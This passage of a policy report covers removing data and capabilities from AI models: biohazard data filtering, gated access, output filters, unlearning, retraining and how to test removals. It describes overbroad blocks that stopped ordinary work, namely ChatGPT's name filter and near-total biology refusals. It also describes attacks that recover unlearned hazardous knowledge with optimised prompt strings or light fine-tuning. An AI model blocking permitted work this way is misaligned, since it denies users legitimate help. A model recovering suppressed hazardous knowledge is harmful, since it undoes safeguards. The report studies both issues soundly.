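Dangerous and useful knowledge overlap far more in biology. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and chemists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. Constantin (2026) gives both examples in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and reports that Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", meaning real help they could not find elsewhere.

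A developer can try to avoid the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They trained some of the models on all the data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

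Their filter had two stages. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious vocabulary, then a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked whether those documents were about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase cut the share removed there to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

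O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions from WMDP, a benchmark that other researchers released in 2024. It tests relatively harmless background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the original multiple-choice version, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a version that didn't show the model the list of options. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered scores slightly more.

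The team found no overall loss on general tests of subjects outside biology, reading comprehension and common sense. That is encouraging, but standard tests may not detect everything a model loses when one document in twelve is removed from its training data. The models were also far weaker than commercial ones, so the experiment can't show how much the same filter would reduce a leading model's ability to help professional biologists. The filter's effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the team had removed. But a filtered model could still use hazardous information that a search tool or a user supplied.

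Filtering also seems to work better for some capabilities than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge appears in a small share of documents. Other researchers found that filtering toxic text did not reliably make models better behaved, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If that explanation is right, filtering toxic text would have done little to change Grok's tendency to fulfil users' requests.

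Later work has tried to make removal more precise and harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents. They also cite findings that a model with less exposure to a harmful subject can be harder to train to refuse questions about it. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the target ability more in larger ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during training, which made the removed knowledge much harder to restore than filtering alone did. They tested this on medical knowledge, which few people would want a real model to lose.

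Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, exclude many viral proteins. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering general-purpose models' training data is effective against some unwanted capabilities but can bring high costs, mistakes and poorer datasets.

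Filtering training data can't change a model that is already on sale. If a government complains about such a model, the provider can promise to filter the data for the next one, but meanwhile it has to restrict what the current model does or who can use it.

### Access by application

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Anthropic therefore keeps the capabilities in the model and decides who may use them.

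The pairing grew out of a blunter system that Anthropic used when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Small AI classifiers checked each conversation and passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5% of sessions. But Constantin reports that the safeguards blocked almost all biology queries, so biologists were affected far more than the average user. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifiers' rules, which cut the number of biology requests they diverted by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results then got through, while the safeguards still blocked sensitive work in virology and toxicology.

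Researchers who needed the blocked material had to get access to Mythos. In September, R&D World described the life sciences programme as invitation-only, limited to selected US organisations and developed with the US government. By November, organisations could apply. Mythos costs the same as Fable, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards reduced performance only slightly on that kind of work. For protein design, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 85.1%, so a biologist can't judge how much the safeguards reduce Fable's performance there.

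Access by application preserves much of the value that forgetting would destroy, and a provider can undo a mistake by admitting someone it turned away. But the scheme favours people who work for organisations that can pass a check. A doctoral student with an unusual project, or a small laboratory in a country the provider knows little about, may do equally legitimate work and still fail the check. The dangerous knowledge also stays in the weights, so the scheme protects nobody if someone steals them. Nor can it work for a model whose weights the developer has published.

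A developer could combine the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a separate database of sensitive material. A filtered model can still use information it receives, which is a weakness of filtering but would be useful here. The model itself would contain little of the sensitive material, and the provider could control the database like any other restricted collection. A similar arrangement makes no sense for nudification, because a user's credentials cannot substitute for the consent of the person in the picture.

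### A test for capability requests

A reviewer can decide most capability requests by looking at five things: how severe the harm is, how easily people can get the same help elsewhere, how much legitimate users would lose, whether anyone can reverse a mistake, and what authority the requester has.

| | Sexualised images of real people | Hazardous biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious and immediate for each victim | Possibly many deaths, but hard to estimate |
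| Availability elsewhere | Carries no weight, since each picture is a new injury | Carries great weight, since textbooks contain much of it |
| Loss to legitimate use | Small | Large for biologists and doctors |
| Reversibility | A provider can relax a filter, but a victim can't recall a picture | A provider can relax a filter, but must retrain to restore filtered data |
| Authority | Legislators have decided | Often unclear |

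The provider should consider authority first, because it determines whether the provider has a choice. The provider must comply with a valid order or challenge it, and can use the other four criteria to comply as narrowly as the order allows. If it receives only a request, it can use those criteria to decide whether to act at all.

Whether a capability is available elsewhere needs the most care. After the June directive, Anthropic tested the behaviour that had worried the government and found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. If so, shutting down Fable 5 prevented very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a failure takes the user beyond existing tools. This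 is a sensible measure, but if five companies each keep a dangerous capability because the other four offer it, nobody removes it. A refusal to remove a capability on this ground should therefore lapse when the alternatives disappear, and regulators may need to approach all the companies at once.

When estimating the loss to legitimate users, a reviewer should count the people who depend on the capability, because an average over all users hides their losses. The reviewer should also count losses that outlast the dispute. For example, to get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic added a classifier that it said flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

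A provider can restrict a capability too much or too little, and either mistake may be hard to reverse. It can relax an overly broad filter the next day, but it can't get back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, this favours a temporary filter over permanent removal, and delay over publishing the weights.

Suppose that after a fatal poisoning, an interior ministry asks a provider to make its chatbot forget everything about a common pesticide. The letter cites no law, so it is a request, not an order. The chatbot adds little to what is printed on the container. Farmers and vets need accurate answers about the product, and parents whose child has swallowed some need them within minutes. The provider should refuse to remove the subject, check that the chatbot declines to help people who say they want to hurt someone, and tell the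 ministry what it has done. If the ministry still disagrees, it can ask a judge for an order and explain its reasons.

### Who should apply the test

A company that applies this test by itself has a financial interest in the answer. It may keep a harmful feature because users like it, or block a useful one because a scandal would cost it more than complaints from a few biologists. X first responded to the Grok pictures by keeping the feature for paying customers. Anthropic's incentives look better, but it still writes the safeguards, decides who qualifies for an exemption and sells both versions of the model. A laboratory that is refused an exemption has no obvious right to an independent decision. Companies also lack some of the evidence, because intelligence agencies have information about weapons programmes that they won't share with a software firm.

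Governments have that evidence, but they can misuse the power too. A ministry that dislikes strikes could call advice on organising them a dangerous capability. There would be no author to object, and users might assume the chatbot had never been able to help much with strikes. Even a government with honest motives can get the facts wrong, and in June the company had no written evidence to respond to.

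Anthropic argued at the time that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and technically sound. The argument is good, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. The EU's nudification ban comes closest to that standard, since elected legislators defined the forbidden capability in public, included an exception for consent and left companies to work out the safeguards. But they took most of a year after the Grok episode, which is too slow for a model that might soon help someone make a weapon.

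Urgent cases therefore need a faster route with some of the same protections. A government could issue a temporary order on secret evidence if it named the capability as narrowly as possible and a judge with security clearance, helped by independent technical experts, reviewed the evidence within days. The deadline would have to be that short. The June controls lasted only 18 days, and by Anthropic's account the model they shut down had already reached hundreds of millions of people.

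## Choosing between filters, unlearning and retraining

A provider that grants a request or receives a binding order must then decide how deep in the system to act. It can stop its chatbot from fetching a page, block certain answers before users see them, train the model further, or build a new model without the material. The deeper remedies can remove more, but they take longer, usually cost more and are harder to limit to one country or one kind of question. Search engines have mostly avoided this choice because European law requires only a shallow, deliberately limited remedy from them.

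### Limits of name and place

Delisting applies only to searches for a person's name, and for several years nobody knew where in the world it had to apply. Google at first delisted links on its European sites, such as google.fr, but not on google.com, so someone in Paris could find a hidden link by switching sites. In 2015 CNIL ordered Google to delist on every version of its search engine worldwide. Google refused, though it offered to hide links from anyone whose internet address placed them in the requester's country. CNIL fined it €100,000 in 2016.

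In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law requires search engines to delist a link in all the member states but not in the rest of the world, where many countries don't recognise a right to delisting or weigh it differently against access to information. The search engine must also prevent people in the EU from reaching the link through a foreign version, or at least seriously discourage them. An employer in New York who searches for the person's name will therefore still find the old report, while one in Lyon won't. National authorities can still order worldwide delisting in a particular case if their own law supports it.

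An AI provider can copy both limits with a retrieval rule or an output filter, but not by changing weights that all its users share. It could keep a separate European version of the weights, but would then have to test and run two models and update both whenever it granted another request.

### Dropping a source from retrieval

If an answer disappears when staff switch web search off, the simplest remedy is to stop the chatbot from fetching the page the answer came from. Staff add the page's address to an exclusion list, which costs almost nothing and can take effect within minutes. The model's weights stay the same. The page stays online, often with copies at other addresses, so the provider may need to exclude pages by text as well as by address.

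The provider must also look for copies it has stored itself. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists places where information can persist after someone deletes the original record, including caches, an assistant's memory of past conversations, and vector indexes. These indexes represent passages as lists of numbers so that software can find text with a similar meaning. A chatbot may have saved a summary of the page in its memory before the provider excluded the page, and that summary can bring the same fact into a later conversation.

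A provider can remove the article only from the data stores it controls. If a law firm has loaded the article into its own assistant, the firm has to remove it. Xu and colleagues warn that the firm's confirmation doesn't prove it has done so.

### Output filters

An output filter checks the draft answer instead of the sources. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code against public code. If it finds a match or near match, it withholds the suggestion. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of a safeguard already in use.

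MemFree is a filter that works while the model is writing. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether it would complete a sequence of words from a blocked text. If so, the model has to use its next most likely token. In tests, this slowed the models by 1% to 8%. But MemFree catches only exact matches, so a misspelling, an extra space or a line break was enough to get past it. The models often produced such changes when MemFree rejected their first choice, and the user then got nearly the same text. A provider that wants to block Ines Falk's lyrics therefore needs a filter that recognises near matches, which will also block more parodies and quotations.

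A provider can often deploy a filter within a day and remove it just as quickly. The filter adds a small amount of computation to every answer. The material remains in the model's weights, so anyone who uses the model without the filter can still extract it.

For personal data, CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist. Such rules can recognise names, addresses and similar details in a draft and replace them with placeholders. They also protect people who have never filed a request. Someone could steal a blacklist, and gaps in the answers can reveal who is on it. If a chatbot describes every member of a town council except one, users may guess that the missing member objected.

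General rules suit an insurance assistant because it seldom needs to name anyone. A general-purpose chatbot will also need a list for cases like Martin Keller's. The content of each entry matters a great deal, as OpenAI discovered in 2024.

### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late November 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it would begin an answer, delete the text and show an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that when users asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, the chat ended in the same way. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

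Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes ChatGPT's failures on certain names to a hard-coded filter. Willison (2024) also pointed out that the names worked normally through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The models could therefore still write the names, and the filter protected the people named only from users of OpenAI's own apps.

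Hood's case has the clearest origin. ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. In 2023 he threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to respond. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, but the filter users encountered blocked everything about him. Turley, an American law professor, had publicised a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make ChatGPT delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name.

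OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, and had unblocked it by 3 December. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other names still caused errors. OpenAI told the New York Times that it did not comment on individual cases.

OpenAI never explained which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to block. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, which disrupted the professor's travel and banking for years. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected to the block, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had not asked for a block,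 and nobody found a reason for the block on Faber, a television presenter. Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI over false statements, was not blocked. Complaints explain Hood's case, and probably Turley's and Scorza's, but they don't reveal a consistent rule.

The blocks affected many people who had never complained. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not ask ChatGPT to sort a class list. When the engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of a maths problem, the chat ended without showing the user why. A website owner could have used the same trick to stop ChatGPT from processing a page. Turley didn't regard the block as a remedy. He objected to being falsely accused and then "effectively erased", and said OpenAI had never contacted him.

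As with the false story about Maria Huber, the filter should target the claim, not the whole name. For Hood, it should catch any statement that he took bribes or went to prison for taking them. A second, smaller model can check drafts for the claim however the chatbot words it, though it will make some mistakes and use more computing than a search for two words. The provider should also offer the filter to business customers, since CNIL expects it to give them the means to apply such measures.

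### Training the model to decline

Further training can suppress an answer in the model itself. The developer collects questions about the target, pairs each with a reply such as "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. This changes the weights, but *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as suppression because the model may keep the knowledge and learn not to give it.

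Training a model to refuse certain questions takes little computing compared with the original training. A careful developer can expect to spend days or weeks on it, mostly writing varied examples and testing the result. The change is part of the weights, so it is more useful than a filter when the developer publishes the model. It can also catch rewordings that a text-matching filter would miss. The drawback is that refusals spread, so a model that has learned to decline questions about Martin Keller's conviction may also start declining questions about other finance directors.

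The same training can teach a correct answer, such as Keller's acquittal on the theft charge. But Ren and colleagues also list methods that train a model on deliberately wrong answers to displace the right ones. A provider shouldn't use these for real people, because replacing an accurate statement about someone with a false one creates a new problem under the GDPR's accuracy principle.

### Approximate unlearning

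Developers who want to weaken the knowledge itself usually turn to approximate unlearning. They try to make the model resemble one that never trained on the material, without repeating the original training. The basic objective that Ren and colleagues describe is:

total = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. To calculate it, the developer takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averages the results over the text. Ordinary training lowers the loss. The forget set contains the material to remove. Because its loss has a minus sign in front, training can lower the total by making the model worse at predicting that material. Researchers call this gradient ascent.

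The retain set contains material the model should still handle well. If the model's predictions on this material get worse, the second term rises and counteracts the change. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of this effect. At zero, nothing protects the rest of the model's knowledge, while at a very high value the model keeps almost all its knowledge of the forget set. Xu and colleagues give a general version with an optional third term that penalises large changes from the original weights.

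This objective has a weakness because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives the next word of Falk's song a probability of 90%, which is a loss of about 0.1. At a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 and the model will rarely produce the line. Training continues past that point because lowering the probability to one in a million raises the loss to 13.8 and lowers the total by another 9.2. With λ at 1, that gain outweighs a rise in the retain-set loss from 2 to 8, at which point the model would write near-gibberish.

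Negative preference optimisation, a variant from 2024, makes this collapse much slower. It compares the probability the model now gives the unwanted text with the probability the original model gave it, and changes the model less as the current probability falls further below the original. Other variants change the protective term, for example by penalising any drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set. A different family of methods scrambles the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it) whenever the unwanted subject comes up. The paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark proposed such a method for hazardous knowledge.

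One unlearning run takes far less computing than retraining, but developers may need many runs. Wei and colleagues found most methods so sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes that good results required an extensive search. Repeated requests make unlearning harder because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have altered. The knowledge may also remain in the model. Ren and colleagues review findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave more like suppression, so a provider should not promise a requester that unlearning has deleted anything.

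### How the quick remedies compared on copyright

In 2024 Wei and colleagues published CoTaEval, the first benchmark to compare many of these remedies for copyrighted text. To simulate memorisation, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on news articles. They then gave it the opening of an article and used eight metrics to score how similar its continuation was to the original. They also tested whether it could still answer factual questions about the articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

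| Remedy | Win rate at avoiding copying | Facts from blocked articles | General knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Written instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree filter | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 30.3% | 26.9 | 27.9 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 64.1% | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
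| Preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

The win rate is the chance that a remedy did better than another randomly chosen remedy on a random article and measure. It ranks the remedies but doesn't show what share of copying each one prevented. R-CAD looks up the blocked text closest to the question, runs the model a second time and subtracts that text's influence from the choice of words. This roughly halved the speed. Its score for facts depends on the lookup failing to find the article, and fell to 5.7 in a test where the lookup always found it.

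Gradient ascent with a retain set was effective at reducing copying but cut the factual score by more than half. The score also fell by more than half, from 40.6 to 16.2, on articles that nobody had asked to block. Although the retain set was meant to limit the damage, gradient ascent alone did less harm, perhaps because it also reduced copying less. Preference optimisation, which rewards the model for declining, preserved general knowledge better, but the model's conversation score fell from 4.7 to 2.4 out of 10.

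The instruction did surprisingly well on the 7B model for something that takes almost no effort to add. When the articles were supplied as retrieved text, it had the highest win rate, 59.1% against MemFree's 45.7%. On Llama 2 70B, however, MemFree won 62.8% and the instruction only 28.4%. A provider therefore can't choose a remedy based on results from another model and has to repeat the comparison on its own.

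CoTaEval is now mainly of historical interest. It used models from 2023 and did not test negative preference optimisation or methods that scramble internal representations. Newer methods, such as the MAGE system from 2026, still damage a model's knowledge of facts related to the target. Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that reported results depend on how researchers define the target, which data they retain and whether they try to recover the removed knowledge. A better score in a newer paper may therefore reflect an easier test.

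### Sharded training and replay

A developer can reduce the computation needed for exact removal by planning for it before training. In sharded training, the developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers. Bourtoule and colleagues published this method in 2021 under the name SISA. To remove a document, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model, because the other models never trained on the document.

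With 20 shards, one request requires 5% of the original training. The saving disappears as requests accumulate. Each randomly placed request has a 19 in 20 chance of missing a given shard, so the expected share of shards that *n* requests touch is:

share = 1 − (19/20)ⁿ

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) studies another exact method, which replays the training. The developer records the order of the data, the random numbers and the other settings, and saves copies of the model along the way. To delete a document, the developer returns to the last copy saved before the document first appeared and repeats the rest of the training without it. To delete several, the developer has to start before the earliest one. On average, deleting *n* documents means repeating about *n*/(*n* + 1) of the run, which is half for one document and about 95% for 20.

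| Requests, one document each | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Recorded training to replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

These figures apply only if the developer handles the requests together. Retraining one shard for each of 20 separate requests would take as much computation as training the whole system again. Google received about 20 delisting requests an hour in 2024. At that rate, three hours of requests would require an AI provider to retrain nearly every shard.

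Even one request can reach that point. If fan sites have posted Falk's song on 60 pages scattered through the training data, removing it affects about 95% of the shards. A developer could use 1,000 shards, so that 60 pages affect only 6% of them, but each model would then learn from a thousandth of the data. Large language models depend on huge amounts of text, so splitting the data into even 20 shards would probably weaken them too much. The provider would also have to run all the models for every answer.

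Replay avoids that loss of quality because it produces a single model trained on all the remaining data. In one test, Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the records from a training run on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The replayed model matched a separately trained reference in all 2,775,208,960 stored numbers. But the replay took almost as long as the original run, at 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183. The tests used a single processor and fairly short runs on existing models. A developer can't apply the method to a model whose training it didn't record for replay.

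Sharding makes more sense for small additions to a model. Abdullah X cites newer systems that keep different data in separate add-on components. A company that adapts a model for several hospitals could keep each hospital's data in its own component and delete that component if the hospital withdraws its data. The large shared model would still contain whatever it had learned from the web.

### Full retraining in batches

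CNIL considers full retraining the most effective remedy because it erases or corrects the data within the model itself. It is also the slowest, since preparing, training and testing a large model can take months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. No provider will spend that to remove one phone number, but a single retraining can handle many requests. Spread over the 177,000 delisting requests that Google received in 2024, $100 million would come to about $565 each.

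The extra cost is lower still if the provider was going to train a new model anyway, because it then only has to find and delete the documents. CNIL accepts periodic retraining that deals with many requests at once. The GDPR's deadline for replying will often pass before the next retraining, so CNIL suggests using filters until then. This is sensible if the new model is trained from scratch. Developers often produce a new version by training an old model further, and that version can retain what the old one memorised even if the document has been deleted from the dataset.

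Retraining also requires the original data, and CNIL does not oblige a developer that cannot identify the people in its data to keep it just to handle requests. Deleting the data protects privacy, but the developer must then assemble a new dataset before it can retrain, which is the most effective remedy. CNIL also encourages lists of people who object before their data is collected, so that developers can leave it out from the start. These lists need the same protection as a filter's blacklist.

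Earlier versions of a model can remain in use after retraining, so CNIL recommends that providers encourage recipients to delete or replace them, if necessary through contracts that require the use of an updated version. The provider may also need to keep its filter, since a retrained model can still guess or infer the same fact.

The law behind these requests may change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their position on amendments to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would expressly let companies rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data when developing and running AI, without asking for consent (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already claim this basis, but lawyers dispute it. The position keeps a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). It also leaves the definition of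 personal data as it is, despite the European Commission's proposal to change it (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In *AI*, a statement on the vote, the privacy organisation noyb says the change would create massive loopholes for AI.

None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the member states. Stroebele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. If the new article passes, people will find it harder to argue that a company needed their consent for training. They could still object to the processing, so providers would be unwise to abandon their plans for removing data.

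### Matching the remedy to the request

A provider should first establish what the person, rightsholder or government wants to stop, then use the shallowest remedy that stops it. This limits the effect on everyone else and usually works soonest. A deeper remedy is worth adding when the complaint concerns the stored data, when the weights are public, or when the provider can make the change during the next training run at little extra expense. If the weights are already public, the provider can change only later versions of its model.

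| Request | Remedy now | At the next training | Remedy to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People:** private phone number | General filter for contact details; drop the source page from retrieval | Delete the number from the data | Wrong numbers as training answers |
| **People:** false accusation | Filter for that claim about that person | Train the model to decline or answer correctly | Block on the whole name |
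| **People:** old conviction | Retrieval rule and filter for questions about the person | Usually nothing, if the fact should stay findable in other ways | Unlearning the fact for every question |
| **People:** valid objection to training | Exclusion from future data collection; temporary filter | Train afresh without the data, in a batch | A filter as the only remedy |
| **Works:** memorised lyrics | Near-match filter with room for short quotations | Delete copies of the lyrics from the data | Unlearning that also erases facts about the song |
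| **Works:** article copied from a web page | Limit on copying from retrieved text, or exclusion of the page | Nothing, unless the model has memorised it too | Retraining |
| **Works:** protected character | Filter for new stories and pictures | Train the model to decline to create them | Block on the character's name |
| **Capabilities:** sexualised images of real people | Filter for prompts and finished images | Train the model to decline | A list of victims |
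| **Capabilities:** hazardous biology | Filter, with access by application for researchers | Filter the training data if tests show an acceptable loss | Unlearning as the only safeguard |

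## Checking that a removal worked and lasts

A search engine can check a delisting in seconds by searching for the person's name and looking for the link. A host can check just as quickly that a file is gone. But the file may be back the next day, because anyone with a copy can upload it to a new address that the old notice doesn't cover. AI providers have a similar problem, since later training can restore what they removed. It is also much harder for them to check that a removal worked in the first place, because there is no link or file they can look for in a model.

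### Keeping copies down

Copyright owners call the repeated re-uploading of removed material "whack-a-mole". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020) cites a complaint from the publisher Elsevier that the same books returned to the same sites hundreds of times. Some sites deliberately keep spare addresses for each file and switch to the next when one is removed after a notice. Courts have mostly refused these sites the safe harbour. On honest sites, material returns because many users post it. By 2019 people were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and section 512 doesn't require a host to search for copies that nobody has reported.

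Many rightsholders want a "stay-down" duty. Under the Authors Guild's version, a host that knows of an infringement would lose its safe harbour unless it took reasonable measures against further copies. It would have to remove copies that the same user reposted, and any others it could recognise from information the rightsholder had supplied.

Hosts recognise copies mainly by hash or by fingerprint. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single pixel usually produces a different one. A fingerprint describes what a person would hear or see, such as the pattern of the strongest notes in a recording, so it still matches after someone compresses the file or trims the ending. YouTube built its own fingerprinting system, Content ID, and smaller platforms can buy one from companies such as Audible Magic.

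A match shows that two files share material, but not whether the uploader has a licence or is quoting the work in a review. Some rightsholders offered to limit stay-down to identical or full-length copies, but industry groups replied that even a full-length copy can be fair use. Start-ups feared the cost, and Wikimedia doubted that any existing tool could handle all its text, images, audio and video. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that section 512 had lost the balance Congress intended. It still advised against a stay-down duty without much more study, because it had little evidence from countries that had tried one.

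Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms that publish large amounts of user-uploaded material are liable for infringing uploads unless they have made their "best efforts" to get permission and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. After a notice, they must remove the work and make best efforts to stop it from coming back. Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike down the duties to keep works out, arguing that they forced platforms to filter everything users post.

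In the CJEU's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the judges agreed that large platforms would have to use automatic filters, since nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. They also agreed that this restricts freedom of expression. They upheld the duties because the directive limits them:

- Platforms must not block lawful uploads. This is an obligation to achieve a result, whereas keeping infringing works out requires only best efforts.
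- A filter that may not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material is incompatible with freedom of expression.
- Platforms need to act only on works for which rightsholders have supplied the necessary information.
- Nobody can require a platform to block an upload if it would have to make its own independent assessment of whether the upload is legal.
- Users can complain about a block, and a human must review the complaint.

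In practice, these limits favour blocking obvious copies automatically and having people review the rest. The directive doesn't cover a chatbot that writes its own answers, but the same approach would suit a filter for Ines Falk's lyrics.

AI providers can also use fingerprints to find copies of a song in newly collected training data. But fingerprints don't help with a fact about a person, because a model can word it in many different ways. Staff have to prompt the model to find out whether it still gives that fact.

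### What a clean answer proves

The simplest test is to ask the model directly for the removed information. A wrong answer or a refusal is some evidence that the removal worked, but the model may have learned to decline only that question. Testers therefore rephrase the question, ask it in other languages, and reverse it by giving the answer and asking for the subject. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ordinary changes to the questions significantly changed how successful a removal appeared.

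In an extraction test, the tester tries to make the model produce the original text, for example by supplying its opening lines. One measure compares the length of the text with the length of the shortest prompt that produces it:

compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

If a prompt of 10 tokens makes the model write 100 tokens of a song, the ratio of output to prompt is 10, and most of the song must have come from the model. Feng and colleagues point to a model whose ratio for Harry Potter material was the same after other researchers tried to remove the books from it. A high ratio is strong evidence that a removal failed, but a low one is inconclusive because the tester may not have found the best prompt.

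A tougher test is to train the model a little more on other material and see whether the removed knowledge returns. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which unlearning cut a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A small amount of further training brought it back to 62.4%. Many researchers take results like this as proof that unlearning only hides knowledge.

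### Tests that add the answer

Feng and colleagues question that conclusion because a test may teach the model the information it is meant to detect. They argue that current tests can make unlearning look worse or better than it is. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional authors, who were invented after the model's release. Training the model on some of the questions significantly improved its answers to the others, even though those were about different people. The model could not have remembered those answers, so the questions must have shared patterns that helped it guess.

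Prompts can add information too. One common attack uses software to find a string of 100 tokens that makes a model answer questions it should have forgotten. For a model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information. With this attack, a model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Storing that many correct answers takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them all.

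To test whether this happens in practice, the team trained a copy of a small model on the test questions and optimised a string against that copy. Putting the string before the same questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not had the extra training, so the improvement must have come from the string.

Test results also depend on how the model is asked to answer. With an attack string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter from A to D but only 26.3% when it wrote the answer. In another comparison, one unlearning method looked moderately successful when the model chose letters but seemed to make it *more* likely to reveal the answers when it wrote freely. A provider that tests a chatbot with multiple-choice questions may therefore learn little about what its users will see.

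Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test may add, reporting that limit, and testing several answer formats. They tried only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks, but that is enough to show that these tests can mislead. Running the same test on a model that never had the material is a useful extra precaution. If further training improves both models equally, the training probably taught them the answers.

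### Testing whether data were in the training set

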